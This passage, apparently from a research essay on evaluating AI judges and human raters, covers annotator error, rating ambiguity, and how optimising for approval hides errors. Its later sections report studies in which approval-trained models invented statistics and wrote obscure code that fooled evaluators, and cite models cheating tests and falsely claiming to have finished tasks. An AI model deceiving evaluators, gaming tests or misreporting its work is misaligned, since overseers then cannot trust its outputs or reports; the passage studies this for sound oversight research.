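A withdrawn label is good evidence of error only if the annotator withdrew it for the right reason. In the item about newspaper preprints from the first section, one annotator chose contradiction because the text gave the price as 5 or 6 cents, not $5. Two of the three peers accepted this explanation, but the annotator later rejected it. That was correct, since the text gives no upper price. But by then the annotator had also read two explanations of why neutral was the right label, and may have recognized the mistake or may have given way after noticing that no one else had chosen contradiction.

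Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed names to weaken such pressure and had the annotators work separately. But a label with one explanation still looks like a minority view beside a label with several, and the study's tests cannot rule out an effect. The researchers ranked labels by how likely they were to be errors and measured each ranking by average precision, on which a random order scores 14.7 and a perfect one 100. Ranking by how many of 100 crowd workers had chosen the label in the earlier collection scored 32.5, while ranking by how many explanations the three peers approved scored 46.5. The researchers infer that a few trained annotators detect errors better than a large crowd. That may be right, but an annotator withdrew a label only after reading explanations written by the three peers, so the peers, unlike the crowd workers, may have influenced which labels were withdrawn.

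Deference to peers cannot explain all of the annotators' judgments of their own explanations. The published counts imply that annotators failed to confirm 61 of their own explanations for neutral labels, and that a majority of their peers accepted 35 of those. Annotators also stood by 92 of their neutral explanations that their peers rejected. To separate persuasion from deference, researchers could ask annotators to review their own explanations alone first, then again alongside their peers' explanations.

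A stubborn annotator causes the opposite problem, because someone who never retracts has an error rate of zero by this test. Chew and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that retraction depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. In their model, the standard deviation on the log-odds scale was 1.19 between annotators and 0.05 between items. A typical annotator retracted about 7% of the time. An annotator one standard deviation more willing to retract would do so about 21% of the time, and one a standard deviation less willing about 2%. These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators, but they suggest that people reviewing the same kind of material differ greatly in how readily they retract.

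Annotators' retraction rates may reflect how strictly they review as much as how often they err. When Chew and colleagues modelled all the second-round verdicts together, the verdicts varied much more with who reviewed an explanation (a standard deviation of 1.08) than with who wrote it (0.13). Some reviewers were much stricter than others, but everyone's labels fared about equally well.

The odds that annotators would retract a label were also about a third lower on ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues take this as a sign that people found their own choices coherent on items where others disagreed. The result is partly circular, because they coded an item as ambiguous if at least one annotator accepted a second label. An annotator who refuses to drop their own mistaken label can therefore make the item count as ambiguous. Chew and colleagues also warn that stable patterns of agreement between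 particular annotators don't prove that several readings are valid. Two people might agree because both pay too much attention to words that the sentences share.

Peer review would catch some mistakes that annotators stand by, but it can also count a defensible reading as an error. Another item says that students of human misery "can savor its underlying sadness and futility", and asks whether they will be delighted to see how sad it is. One annotator chose entailment, and later stood by it, because to savour something implies delight in it. Only one of the three peers agreed, so the explanation failed peer review. The peers may have had good grounds for preferring another sense of "savour", but taking pleasure in something is an ordinary sense of the word, so the reading is defensible even though most of them rejected it. Agreement on labels rose from 0.35 to 0.69 after peer review, but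 this is weak evidence that the deleted labels were errors. Deleting labels that most people reject tends to raise agreement whether those labels were mistakes or minority readings.

Retraction also works better for two sentences than for a long report. With two sentences, everything relevant is on the page, and an annotator who made a slip can find it by rereading them. But suppose the judge of the migraine report had written that it was clear, well organised and based on trials. A month later, the judge could reread that explanation and find nothing wrong with it, because it doesn't mention the dates, which the judge never looked at.

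### Rating the same thing twice

Researchers can also test annotators against themselves by having them rate the same item again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated or similar items in two datasets of human ratings. They compared each annotator's scores, given on a 100-point scale, only with that annotator's other scores, so deference to colleagues is unlikely to explain a change. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of AI responses, scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 closely matched pairs (20%). In PluriHarms, whose annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, scores differed by at least that much in 240 of 673 pairs (36%). The PluriHarms figure includes pairs of prompts that were similar but not equivalent, some of which should have received different scores.

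The clearest cases are the 44 in which a PRISM annotator gave different scores to exactly the same prompt and response. One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as involving no real preference, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. In one of the 14, an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator may have seen it differently each time. Four more cases looked like confusion or inattention, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. Like the causes in the preference study, these categories rest on what outside readers found plausible. The cases were also selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show how often annotators answer at random.

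When a judge scores the same answer differently a second time, at least one of the two scores did not come from a settled standard. This helps to check a judge's claim to have applied one. It doesn't show which score was wrong, or that either was, and both scores for the answer about Kanye could be defensible. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the researchers meant something wider, will pass every repeat test. So will the judge who habitually ignores dates.

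Inconsistency did not simply average out in PluriHarms, where the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. The abstract presents this figure as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators, but the analysis gives it as the gap between the two groups. Filtering did change the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but it is less clear that the new verdicts were better. Someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 will look very consistent, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a model trained on the ratings.

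### The same procedure with language models

If language models could write and review the explanations, researchers could apply the two-round procedure to far more than 500 items. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) tried this on the same sentence pairs with four open models, two with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion. Each model wrote explanations for every label it could justify, then scored them for validity from 0 to 1.

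The instructions allowed the four models to abstain when a label had no reasonable support, but three of them explained all three labels on every item, and the fourth explained an average of 2.87. The human annotators used an average of 1.76 labels per item. A fluent explanation is therefore very weak evidence that a reading is defensible, at least when one of these models wrote it.

Zuo and colleagues also varied what the models were given during the review, which is close to the test that would separate persuasion from deference in people. Average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 when a model scored one explanation at a time, and fell to between 0.50 and 0.73 when it was given all its explanations for the item together. If the alternatives had helped the models identify bad reasons, the lower scores should have picked out more of the labels that human authors had withdrawn. This happened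 only for the larger Llama, whose average precision rose from 18.4 to 22.6, and to 26.8 when it was also given the other models' explanations. For the other three models, adding their own alternatives lowered the scores and made detection slightly worse. Most results stayed close to 14.7, the average precision of a random order.

GPT-4 had done better in the original study, with an average precision of 31.3, but it was scoring explanations that people had written. In a sample exchange that Weber-Genzel and colleagues print, it gives 0.9 both to the contradiction explanation for the newspaper item, which its writer had withdrawn, and to an explanation for neutral that all four annotators accepted. All these models are now old, and stronger ones might do better.

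Zuo and colleagues then tested whether deleting the supposed errors improved training data. They trained two small models to predict how 100 crowd workers would divide over new sentence pairs. Deleting the labels that human authors had withdrawn made the predictions worse. For one model, the divergence from the crowd's answers (0 would be a perfect match) rose from 0.170 to 0.251. Compared with leaving the data alone, deleting the labels that the language models had flagged improved a second measure, the F1 score, but worsened divergence in all but one of 24 comparisons.

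One explanation is that the human authors had withdrawn some defensible readings, perhaps in deference to their colleagues. Another is that the crowd is a poor standard for detecting errors. If 20 of 100 workers make the same mistake, it makes up a fifth of what the trained model has to predict, so deleting it from the training data will appear to make the model worse.

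## When more than one verdict is right

When Zuo and colleagues deleted the labels that annotators had withdrawn, their models may have got worse because some of those labels were right. Researchers who count every disagreement as an error risk the same loss on a larger scale. If a task allows two verdicts and researchers accept only the reference grader's, they are testing how well the judge guesses that grader's interpretation.

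When scores unfairly count a valid interpretation as an error, developers who use them to choose or retrain judges will favour judges that share the reference grader's habits, sometimes over judges that read more carefully. Users who meant the other reading will then get worse verdicts. The fault may be in the wording, but nobody is likely to fix it if the results show only that the judge has a high error rate.

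### What a forced choice leaves out

Guerdan and colleagues' Cheesehead question has two correct answers, yes and no, which makes it a case of *rating indeterminacy*. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* examines how such cases affect tests of AI judges. Most tests use a *forced choice*, where the rater must pick one rating even when two seem right. The alternative is a *response set*, where the rater selects every rating that could reasonably apply.

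Suppose 20% of raters think a comment is clearly toxic, 50% think it is clearly not, and 30% think either answer is reasonable. If they have to choose yes or no, and the undecided raters split evenly, 35% will answer yes and 65% no. If they can instead give a response set, which includes every answer they think is reasonable, 50% will include yes and 80% will include no. But the same 35–65 split would result from a forced choice if 35% of raters thought the comment clearly toxic, 65% thought it clearly not, and nobody was undecided. A website that removes any comment that at least half of raters consider possibly toxic would remove it in the first case and keep it in the second.

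The researchers prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, for example with a "maybe" option that raters must use whenever both yes and no are reasonable. Otherwise, infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same forced choices.

Losing this information can reverse a ranking of judges. Suppose 30 of 100 comments are open to both verdicts, and human raters always answer yes when undecided. One judge shares the raters' view of every comment but answers no when undecided, so it agrees with them on 70. A second judge gets ten of the 70 clear comments wrong but answers yes on the open ones, so it agrees on 90. The second judge scores higher on the forced choices, although it is the only one that made any errors.

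To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They ran each model ten times per item to estimate both its forced choices and its response sets. Nearly all the available human ratings were forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what the human response sets would have been. They tried different values for the probability, called $\beta$, that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the example of the toxic comment, 65 of every 100 raters answered no, and 15 of those 65 would also have accepted yes, so $\beta$ is about 0.23. The researchers could observe the AI judges' response sets, and when the judges rated the fluency of summaries, their $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

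Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed as much as 30% worse than judges chosen by response sets. The 30% gap occurred on the toxicity task, where Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first of eight judges on forced choices and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Mistral Small ranked first on response sets, and Claude's decisions about which outputs to allow were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's were. On the fluency task, the judge ranked first by one forced-choice measure estimated the share of fluent summaries with an error 28 percentage points larger than the best judge's.

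Some rankings did not change. On one task about whether a sentence follows from another, selecting by the usual agreement statistic or by response sets gave the same judge. One measure that compares the full spread of human forced choices with the judge's did nearly as well as response sets until $\beta$ reached 0.2 to 0.3. The human response sets were assumed, so the experiments show that relying on forced choices can lead to the wrong judge, but not how often this happens. Researchers could find out by collecting both kinds of rating on a small sample. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to come close to the results from full response sets.

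This form of charity also penalises a judge that calls everything ambiguous. For each answer, the researchers square the difference between the share of the judge's response sets that include it and the share of human response sets that do. The judge's error is the sum of these squares. For the toxic comment, the human shares are 0.5 for yes and 0.8 for no. A judge that always accepts both answers gets an error of $(1-0.5)^2 + (1-0.8)^2 = 0.29$. A judge that always accepts only no gets $(0-0.5)^2 + (1-0.8)^2$, which is also 0.29.

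But a response set records which answers raters believe are reasonable, and raters can be mistaken. The annotator who chose "contradiction" for the newspaper prices would presumably have included that label in the set. If enough raters make the same mistake, a judge that repeats it will score well.

### One essay with scores of 1, 7 and 8

In a study of Thai bar-exam essays, trained experts disagreed about a question that their instructions didn't resolve. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 answers. Every grader received the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the essay. The examiners didn't see each other's scores.

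In the disputed question, a company replaces its directors and registers the change, but the government has not yet published it in the Royal Gazette. Two of the former directors order 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them, and the seller wants the company to pay. According to the model answer, the company must pay. A company can usually disown such a contract by relying on the registered change of directors, but section 1023/1 of Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code prevents this if the seller acted in good faith.

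One candidate reached the right conclusion and discussed good faith, but cited only section 1023 (the general rule) and section 66 (a company's purposes), and never named section 1023/1. For a correct conclusion, the regulation allows 0–1 points if the reasoning is "unusable", 2–5 if it is "somewhat acceptable", 5–6 if "acceptable", 7–8 if "good" and 9–10 if "very good". It has no rule about omitted section numbers. Examiner A gave the essay 1, B gave it 7 and C gave it 8.

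The examiners agreed that the essay's conclusion was right and that the section number was missing, but they disagreed about what counts as legal reasoning. The essay contained most of what it needed if reasoning means just the argument, but lacked the most important part if the argument must also name the law it depends on. Akarajaradwong and colleagues regard both readings as legitimate, which makes the regulation ambiguous on this point as well as vague about where "acceptable" ends and "good" begins.

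Two other essays had the same omission, and the examiners divided over them in the same way.

| Grader | First essay | Second essay | Third essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

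On the other 12 answers, Examiner A's average was 5.5, compared with 6.25 for B and 6.08 for C, so A was not simply a harsh grader. The examiners' agreement on those 12, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73. Including the three disputed essays lowered it to 0.36. The second figure is very uncertain because there are so few answers (its 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.71), but it is clear from the scores that those three essays caused the drop.

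A study of AI judges could have taken its reference verdicts from any of the three examiners. A judge that gave the first essay 7 would have been six points out if the study had used A's verdicts and exactly right if it had used B's. The difference would come entirely from the choice of examiner.

Even here, the ambiguity may not explain the whole gap. The question also had a second part, about a contract signed by the new directors, and each part is worth five points in the model answer. The regulation requires examiners to score each issue separately. Section 1023/1 matters only to the first part, and the essay reached the right conclusion on both. Suppose A gave almost nothing for the first part because of the omission. If the reasoning on the second part was good, that part would still earn about 3.5 to 4 points, for a total of about 4. To give a total of 1, A would have to think poorly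 of the second part too. A may have, but the omission is the only reason the study gives for the score. If it was A's only reason, A applied a defensible reading incorrectly.

B's score has different support, because B was the main grader for this question and supplied its model answer. That answer treats section 1023/1 as the deciding provision, but B still thought an essay could be well reasoned without giving the section number. B's view is good evidence of what the question was meant to test, though the regulation belongs to the Bar Council and B cannot settle its meaning for every examiner.

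A judge can also give a defensible score for a reason that no reading supports. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the three essays 7.5 or 8, close to B's and C's scores. But in its written justifications, it regularly described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete and then assigned the tier for good reasoning because the conclusion was right. The regulation requires separate grades for the conclusion and the reasoning, so this was an error. Anyone who excused Mini's scores because two examiners had given similar ones would miss this error.

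### Tests that reject correct code

Automated tests can be wrong too, even though, unlike examiners, they give the same result every time. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems in which a model has to fix a fault in existing software and hidden tests grade the fix. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve. In at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, the tests rejected correct solutions. A study that used these tests as its reference would have recorded an error whenever a judge correctly approved one of those solutions.

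Tests can reject correct code for different reasons. Suppose a problem asks for a function that converts dates but doesn't name it, and the hidden test requires the name "parse_date". A programmer who chose another name has met every stated requirement. The test accepts only one of several acceptable solutions, much as a forced choice records only one of several acceptable ratings, and the remedy is to state the name or accept others. If the test instead treats 30 February as a valid date, it is broken, because no reading of the problem supports that. A broken test is not evidence that a task is ambiguous, and a study that counts both cases as ambiguity will overstate how much the wording leaves open.

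Some unstated requirements are also fair. A competent programmer asked to repair one function knows not to disable the rest of the program, even if the instructions never mention it. A test for this enforces the task's evident purpose, so a judge that approves code that fails the test has made an error. Whether a hidden requirement is fair depends on whether someone with the instructions and ordinary professional knowledge would have expected it.

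The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems in the audit, out of 500 in the benchmark. Faulty tests make models fail, so a sample of problems that models often fail will have a higher share of faulty tests than the full set. If none of the other problems had faulty tests, the share for the full set would be about 16%, still enough to affect a comparison between models whose scores are a few points apart.

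### Evidence for a second reading

Almost all wording is unclear about something, so a study that treats a disagreement as a difference of interpretation rather than a judging error needs evidence for the particular reading that would justify the verdict.

To judge whether more than one verdict is right, a reader can start with the wording and the purpose of the task. "Reasoning" can plausibly include citing the law, particularly in an exam for people who will have to cite it in court. In the migraine clinic's request, "recent" can plausibly cover ten years if research on the drug moves slowly, but it cannot mean "clearly written". The rest of the instructions can also rule out readings that the wording seemed to allow, as the Thai rule about scoring issues separately does.

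Repeated grading helps show whether the judge applies the reading consistently, particularly when a different output raises the same issue. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro grade all 15 answers three more times, using each model's least random setting. Each model's scores were highly consistent across runs, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.998, 0.945 and 0.877 respectively. GPT-5.4 Pro varied most, and its three scores for one answer had a standard deviation of 1.16 points.

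The repeat tests covered only these models, so the study didn't directly measure whether A would give the first essay 1 again. Scores across the three disputed essays are a partial substitute. A scored all three very low and the other two examiners scored them all fairly high, as they would if each had a settled standard. GPT-5.4 Nano seems less consistent, since it gave the first essay 5.5 and the other two 1 and 0.5. It cited the missing section when justifying low scores, so it appeared to share A's reading. If it applied that reading consistently, it must have had some other reason for the 5.5.

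Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistent in a less useful way, since every score it gave on the 15 answers was either 3.5 or 7.5. Its average on the disputed essays was 4.83, midway between the examiners, but that average reflects its use of only two scores and is little evidence of how it treats a missing citation.

A stricter check is to ask people who have not seen the output. Researchers could give the clinic's request to several headache specialists and ask how old a trial can be and still count as recent. They could ask other Thai examiners how they would grade a correct answer that relies on good faith but doesn't cite section 1023/1. If some of them independently reach the reading that would justify the judge's verdict, they cannot have adopted it to defend that verdict. In the Thai study, B and C graded separately, so neither copied the other. But both had seen the essay, and a fluent essay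 might have made them more forgiving about the citation than they would have been before reading it.

The wording of the question can affect the answer. The same essay could be described as "the candidate explains good faith but omits a number," which invites a generous answer, or "the candidate fails to identify the deciding provision," which invites a harsh one. Readers may also not think of an issue until a real case raises it. The people who wrote the Thai regulation apparently did not anticipate this one. An open question such as "What does good reasoning require?" might therefore produce no mention of omitted citations, which would not be evidence against either reading. Asking about several short invented cases, without indicating which one resembles the disputed output, would avoid some of these problems.

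Small panels can also easily miss minority readings. If one in five qualified readers would hold a particular reading, the chance that none of three randomly chosen readers holds it is $0.8^3$, or about 51%. With five readers the chance is still 33%, and it falls below 5% only with 14 or more. A reading that appears even once deserves attention if the reader gives a reason that the wording supports. A reading's absence from a panel of three is very weak evidence that no qualified reader would hold it.

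### When many judges agree

Language models are cheap enough that a large panel is easy to assemble, and the Thai study shows how one might score disputed essays. On the three disputed essays, 22 of the 26 models had an average score of at least 5, which the researchers count as leaning towards B and C. Three more averaged between 4.5 and 4.83. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A, and no model consistently scored the essays as A did, so A's reading would have been rejected if a defensible reading had to have support from models.

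That result could simply mean that B and C had the better reading. The agreement is also looser than the count of 22 suggests. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro usually treated the omission as lowering the reasoning from good to acceptable, a position between those of the examiners. Sixteen of the 22 averaged between 6 and 8, the range that B and C used.

But the models may also have agreed for reasons unrelated to the merits. One possible reason is that they all worked from the same model answer. Without it, agreement among the three models studied most closely fell from 0.77 to 0.47. Without the regulation but with the model answer, it fell to 0.57. Much of their agreement therefore depended on shared documents. Graders should rely on such documents, but this means each additional model adds less independent evidence.

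Legal skill doesn't seem to explain why the models agreed. Eight of them had also sat the exam, marked by examiners who did not know that any candidate was a machine. Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest total, 8 out of 30, yet as a judge it averaged 6.5 on the disputed essays, close to B. Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that a weak candidate can still recognise a conclusion that matches the model answer and may give most of its credit for that. If so, some of the models that agreed with B and C did so because they paid more attention to the conclusion than to the reasoning. That would be a shared judging error that happened to produce scores within a defensible range.

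The researchers also note that AI judges are usually chosen for how well they agree with a human panel. When two of three examiners share a reading, this method tends to discard any judge that sides with the third. This is a valid concern for future benchmarks, but it cannot explain the pattern among these 26 models, because the researchers did not select them for agreement with B and C.

A standard result in statistics gives a sense of how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ judges is only as precise as the average of

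$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With 26 judges and a correlation of 0.1, the panel is worth about seven independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, it is worth fewer than two. The Thai study cannot supply the correct value of $\rho$ for the disputed essays, since calculating errors would require knowing the right scores, and the examiners' disagreement is about what those scores should be.

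## How training for approval turns latitude into error

The Thai candidates did not know who would mark their essays, and three of them happened to leave out a section number that Examiner A insisted on and Examiner B did not. Suppose a developer trained a model on thousands of B's marks. If B gave little extra credit for section numbers, the model would probably stop citing them, and A would give almost all of its essays very low scores. The examiners would then disagree constantly instead of occasionally, even though neither had changed how they marked.

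An *optimised output* is one that a developer has trained a model to produce, or selected from several candidates, to win a judge's approval. Such training can change how often a judge and a reference disagree and what they disagree about.

### The selection effect

Suppose the migraine expert accepts trials up to five years old. The judge takes the *lenient reading* of "recent", meaning the one that is easiest for a report to satisfy, and accepts trials up to ten years old. A system not trained on the judge's verdicts picks its trials for other reasons, so some of its reports meet both limits, some meet only the judge's, and some meet neither. The judge and the expert agree about reports based on trials that are two or fifteen years old, but disagree when the trials are seven years old. Occasionally the judge fails a sound report that the expert would pass, for example for being too short.

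The developer then has the system write several reports for each request, and trains it to write more like the ones the judge passes. Short reports and reports based on fifteen-year-old trials disappear because the judge fails them. Reports based on seven-year-old trials remain because the judge doesn't penalise them, and they may become more common if older trials are easier to find and summarise. In almost every remaining disagreement, the judge passes a report that the expert fails. If the judge ignored dates entirely, training wouldn't remove reports based on trials more than ten years old either.

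Discarding the outputs a judge rejects is enough to make disagreements one-sided, but it doesn't necessarily make them more frequent. Suppose a judge and an expert disagree on 60 of 200 outputs, 30 in each direction, and both pass another 100. Keeping only what the judge passes leaves 130 outputs, including 30 that the expert rejects, so the rate of disagreement falls from 30% to 23%.

The share rises when the fault helps an output win approval. Suppose one draft in ten contains an impressive statistic with no source, and the judge always prefers a draft that has one. If the system submits its first draft, 10% of its outputs contain such a statistic. If it writes ten drafts and submits the judge's favourite, the figure is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, although the system invents statistics no more often than before. Training then makes the system more likely to write such drafts. This can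 happen whether the judge gives one overall verdict or marks separate rubric criteria. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that optimising research for human approval concentrates its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

One-sided disagreement doesn't prove that the judge is wrong. B's view of legal reasoning is defensible, and would still be defensible if a model learned to write for it. But training changes which outputs the judge and the reference disagree about, so researchers can't assume that ambiguity accounts for the same share of disagreements after training as before.

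### A doubled error rate that barely shows

Suppose a developer trains the system in the earlier numerical example to win the judge's approval, and the researchers repeat the study on 200 new outputs. There are still 20 ambiguous cases, but errors have risen from 40 to 80. The faults also look more plausible, since training has removed the ones that even this judge would notice. The researchers therefore excuse 70% of the errors, up from half.

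| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous cases | 20 | 20 |
| Judging errors | 40 | 80 |
| Errors the researchers excuse | 20 (50%) | 56 (70%) |
| Errors still counted | 20 | 24 |
| Ambiguous cases wrongly counted as errors | 2 | 2 |
| Reported error rate | 11% | 13% |
| True error rate | 20% | 40% |

The true error rate has doubled, but the reported rate has risen by only two percentage points, which readers could easily attribute to chance. If the researchers had kept excusing half of the errors, they would have reported 21%. If they had excused 75%, the reported rate would have stayed at 11%. Had they excused more than 75%, it would have fallen even though the judge had got worse.

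Correcting for ambiguous cases using their old share would still underestimate the error rate. A third of the disagreements were ambiguous before training, and applying that share to the 100 new disagreements would give about 67 errors and an error rate of 33%. But the true share has fallen to a fifth.

Other figures from the same study would be a clearer warning. The raw rate of disagreement rises from 30% to 50%. If the researchers drop excused cases instead of scoring them as correct, the reported error rate rises from 13.6% to 20.6%.

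### Models trained for human approval

The numbers in that example are invented, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how people's error rates changed on two tasks when researchers trained models for approval. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and an average of 34 tests per problem decided whether the program was correct.

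For the reading task, 35 people with experience of similar work had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which model had produced them.

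The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, each with its own reward model, an automated judge that imitates human verdicts. One reward model was built from people's ratings of similar arguments in an earlier experiment, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI responses. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to approximate the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

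| Training signal | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: ratings of arguments | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading: general preferences | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while correctness hardly changed. After the first kind of training, evaluators did worse than chance.

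These figures also make it possible to check whether the new errors were one-sided. An evaluator's error rate $e$ is the share of outputs wrongly approved plus the share wrongly rejected. The difference between those two shares equals the approval rate $a$ minus the rate of correct outputs $c$. The change in wrong approvals is therefore

$$\Delta(\text{wrong approvals}) = \frac{\Delta e + \Delta a - \Delta c}{2}$$

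If $\Delta c$ is close to zero, wrong approvals of programs rose by about 14 percentage points and wrong rejections didn't change. With general preferences, wrong approvals rose by about 8 points and wrong rejections fell by 1. With the ratings of arguments, wrong approvals rose by about 11 points and wrong rejections by about 5, so that shift was only partly one-sided.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the change. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the training signal, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors on the trained model's outputs.

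Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out what had misled them. Both the untrained and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the trained models did so more convincingly. One argument about open-access publishing included made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. When defending a wrong answer, the trained models also contradicted themselves less often and made subtler reasoning errors.

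The trained programming model wrote tangled programs with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on tests than on reading the code. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its evaluator easily found the fault because the code was clear.

Both tasks had fixed answers, so ambiguity can't explain the rise in errors. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the answer to each reading question, and official tests determined whether each program was correct. Some of those tests may have been faulty, but the same tests graded the programs from before and after training. If the task had been to judge whether an argument was "well supported", a researcher could have described many of the same wrong approvals as generous readings of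 the phrase.

When the researchers rewarded the models for correct answers and programs instead of for approval, correctness improved and the evaluators' rate of wrong approvals rose much less.

### Doubts about the reading experiments

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for the reading task. During training, the code cut each passage to about 482 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged 88.6% of those in the training set too short to settle the question. The reward model received no passage at all, so it could reward a convincing argument but could not check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

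They then fixed the version that used general preferences. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed close to 50% in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues' own results don't fully support their claim that the missing text caused the entire original problem. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompts must have mattered too. They also didn't repeat the evaluations with people. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more persuasive on the questions it gets wrong.

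In a reply printed with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they meant the supervision to be flawed. They withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long text against every answer, and they point out that popular training software often shortens inputs. They maintain that the deception of human evaluators was unintended. But the original paper described its methods as standard practice and didn't mention that the reward model never received the passage.

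The criticism limits what the reading experiments can show. Like the migraine judge who never looks at dates, a reward model without the passage can't base its verdict on the fact that decides whether an output is correct. The experiments are reasonable evidence of what happens when developers train a model on such a judge's verdicts, but a poor guide to how much a model would mislead people if its training judge could see the source.

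The programming result is more secure. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems accounted for most of the effect.

All of these models were small, and newer ones are far more capable. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that developers published in 2026 for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. These figures don't show whether reviewers would have missed the misbehavior. Bowkis and colleagues think many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as the work becomes harder to check.

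### More research, more confidence

Three minutes is little time to check an argument about a long passage. In the experiment mentioned in the first section, Recchia and colleagues gave people about 20 minutes per question and access to the web. The 106 participants, all freelancers in the UK, judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and GPT-4 was right on 75% of them. The researchers told participants that the system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

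Participants gave a probability for each answer before they saw GPT-4's response, after they read it and again after their research. After the research, their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, but it still rose, even in a second group of 39 participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Half of all participants received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research, but the list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it.

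Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. In their account, participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. A judge of the migraine report could make the same mistake by confirming that both trials exist and that the report quotes their results accurately, without searching for newer trials.

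Some of the added confidence may have had another cause, since even an unbiased reader could find pages that seem to support the wrong answer to a difficult legal question. Ten more people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and averaged 73% accuracy, about the same as everyone else. This suggests the questions were hard even without a misleading answer to start from. But the two best people in that small group scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers.

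In a separate experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with an older model, GPT-3.5. Half first read arguments for both possible answers, and this group was more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the group's overall accuracy was not clearly better. In the published version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply to these simple methods and offer little evidence about oversight in general.

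These questions also had fixed answers, so the participants' misplaced confidence was not a difference of interpretation. They often worked hard and were still wrong, so effort and confidence are not good evidence that a judge considered the point in dispute, even though researchers may be tempted to excuse a verdict on those grounds when a task is loosely worded.

### When every answer is acceptable

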